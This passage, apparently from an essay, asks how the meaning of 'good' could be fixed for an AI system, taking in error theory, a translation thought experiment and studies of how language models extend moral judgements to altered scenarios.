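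**Step 4, score fit.** The first two candidates satisfy three platitudes each, and the third satisfies one. Armstrong's measure would instead compare each candidate with the staff's past verdicts. That comparison would probably reflect impartiality and welfare but would not test the other two platitudes.

**Step 5, check for ties.** Armstrong's test for splintering, or two classifiers that disagree, could reveal the tie between the first two candidates. Suppose option A gives 10 units of welfare to a mildly ill patient, option B gives 8 to a very ill one, and option C gives 12 to a very ill one. The options score 10, 8 and 12 by total welfare, and 10, 16 and 24 if gains to the very ill count double. C scores higher than A on both candidates, so the system can choose C over A. The candidates rank A and B differently, so the system should ask the staff about that choice.

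**Step 6, check that the best candidate is close enough.** If three platitudes out of four are enough, "good" refers, though its reference is indeterminate between two candidates. But if objectivity counts three times as much as each of the others and the pass mark is two thirds, the best candidates score only 3 out of 6 and "good" refers to nothing. None of the technical methods sets these weights.

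J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce hold that absolute authority is essential to moral claims and that nothing has it, so ordinary moral claims are false. In *The Error in the Error Theory*, Finlay (2008) agrees that nothing has absolute authority but denies that ordinary moral claims therefore fail. For centuries people thought water was an element, but we still take them to have been talking about water. Similarly, a sailor who believes in absolute motion can still truly say that a drifting ship has moved and an anchored one has not.

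Joyce answers that it depends on what the word is for. "Witch" was for picking out women with supernatural powers, and no women have them, so there are no witches. He thinks moral words are like "witch". Finlay thinks moral claims are relative to standards or ends that speakers usually share and so don't mention, and that people can make such claims without absolute authority. His comparison with motion seems persuasive for everyday uses of "good", such as the clinic's. It is weaker for someone who would stop making moral judgements if they gave up (d).

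**Step 7, correct the theory.** If the staff accept Finlay's view, they can drop (d) and keep the word. Arbital made the same kind of correction when it gave up the idea that valid moral arguments persuade everyone. Ku hopes a system could eventually make such revisions itself. The training methods change a model's behavior but don't produce a corrected list of claims that people can check.

### What labels leave out

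The motivation platitude describes what usually happens when someone judges an act to be good, not the good acts themselves. Suppose two systems sort every possible act into "good" and "not good" in the same way, but one tends to do what it has called good and the other only stores its answer. We couldn't tell the two systems apart by their labels, however many we collected.

Engineers could reward a system for doing acts labelled "good". That would connect the label to action, but they could do the same with "legal" or "profitable". This training would not show that the system's concept helps it decide what to do when other considerations conflict, as "good" helps us.

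This matters for translation. In a hypothetical case, islanders praise and encourage whatever they call "zam", which includes revenge killings, and teach their children to do it. They use "dro" for acts they think foolish, and by chance it covers just the acts that we call good. A classifier trained on our labels would match "good" with "dro". A human translator would probably choose "zam" and conclude that the islanders have mistaken or very different moral views. Robinson describes a milder case, in which an anthropologist can't tell whether a foreign practice is a strange morality, a strange religion or an elaborate code of etiquette. The main evidence is the practice's role in people's lives, which a list of the acts it permits leaves out.

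Studies show that what language models say about morality can be inconsistent with the choices they make. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rates models' moral explanations using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. The explanations cluster at the highest stages regardless of model size, whereas most human adults are at stage 4. Some models also give high-stage justifications for choices that belong to a lower stage. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar gaps between the abstract principles models state and their judgements of particular cases.

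### How language models extend moral concepts

A language model has read far more moral judgements than any engineer could label, so it might extend "wrong" to new cases better than a system that learned only from labelled examples. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 short scenarios from earlier psychological studies. They changed a few words in each scenario to give it a different meaning. Then 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

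The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but only at about 0.5 to 0.64 on the new versions. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42 and those of Centaur, a model trained on psychological experiments, moved by 1.25. The table gives some average ratings before and after the change.

| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
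|---|---|---|
| Shutting an elevator door on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Stopping a wife from leaving home or seeing others → from leaving earth or seeing aliens | −3.00 → −0.06 | −3.98 → −3.67 |

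The study is careful, and its instructions said that strange words were not errors. But most of the new scenarios describe familiar acts in unusual sentences, so they test attention to wording as much as the ability to extend a concept. The models were also weak even by the standards of 2025, and current models may well do much better. The main lesson is about method, since a near-perfect correlation on familiar cases was very little evidence of what would happen on the new ones, just as a perfect training score was little evidence of what would happen with lions in snow.

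Other models have changed their judgements too much, and for the wrong reasons. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) added irrelevant emotional pictures and stories to existing moral tests. These shifted models' judgements by more than 30 percent, even in clear cases. Irrelevant details such as smells and noise also affect human judgements, so a model could have learned this weakness from us. Either way, an engineer who used a model's verdicts as labels would have to check that they were stable.

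Larger models come closer to average human choices, but slowly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one group or another. A tenfold increase in a model's parameters reduced its distance from human preferences by about 21 percent, so a hundredfold increase would reduce it by about 37 percent. This distance measures agreement with the people surveyed, not moral correctness. Another model, Delphi, was trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected when Delphi's developers presented it as a future source of moral judgement and not just a summary of its data.

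Some evidence suggests that general statements help where examples fall short. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test using MoralExceptQA, a set of cases about when it is acceptable to break a rule. A model predicted people's answers better when prompts led it through the steps of human reasoning about such cases than when it was given ordinary prompts. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models on written reasoning from particular moral theories, using 680 ambiguous scenarios. In new scenarios, alignment with the chosen theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences. The models had learned to extend a theory already chosen for them, which is easier than working out what "good" means to people who accept parts of both theories.

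Models seem to represent more than one moral concept. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained linear probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions overlapped but were distinct. The directions for moral dilemmas came only partly from the concerns in conflict and were mostly specific to the conflict itself. A search for the referent of "good" could therefore start with several candidates already in the model. As with the truth probes, however, a model could have a direction for fairness and never act on it.
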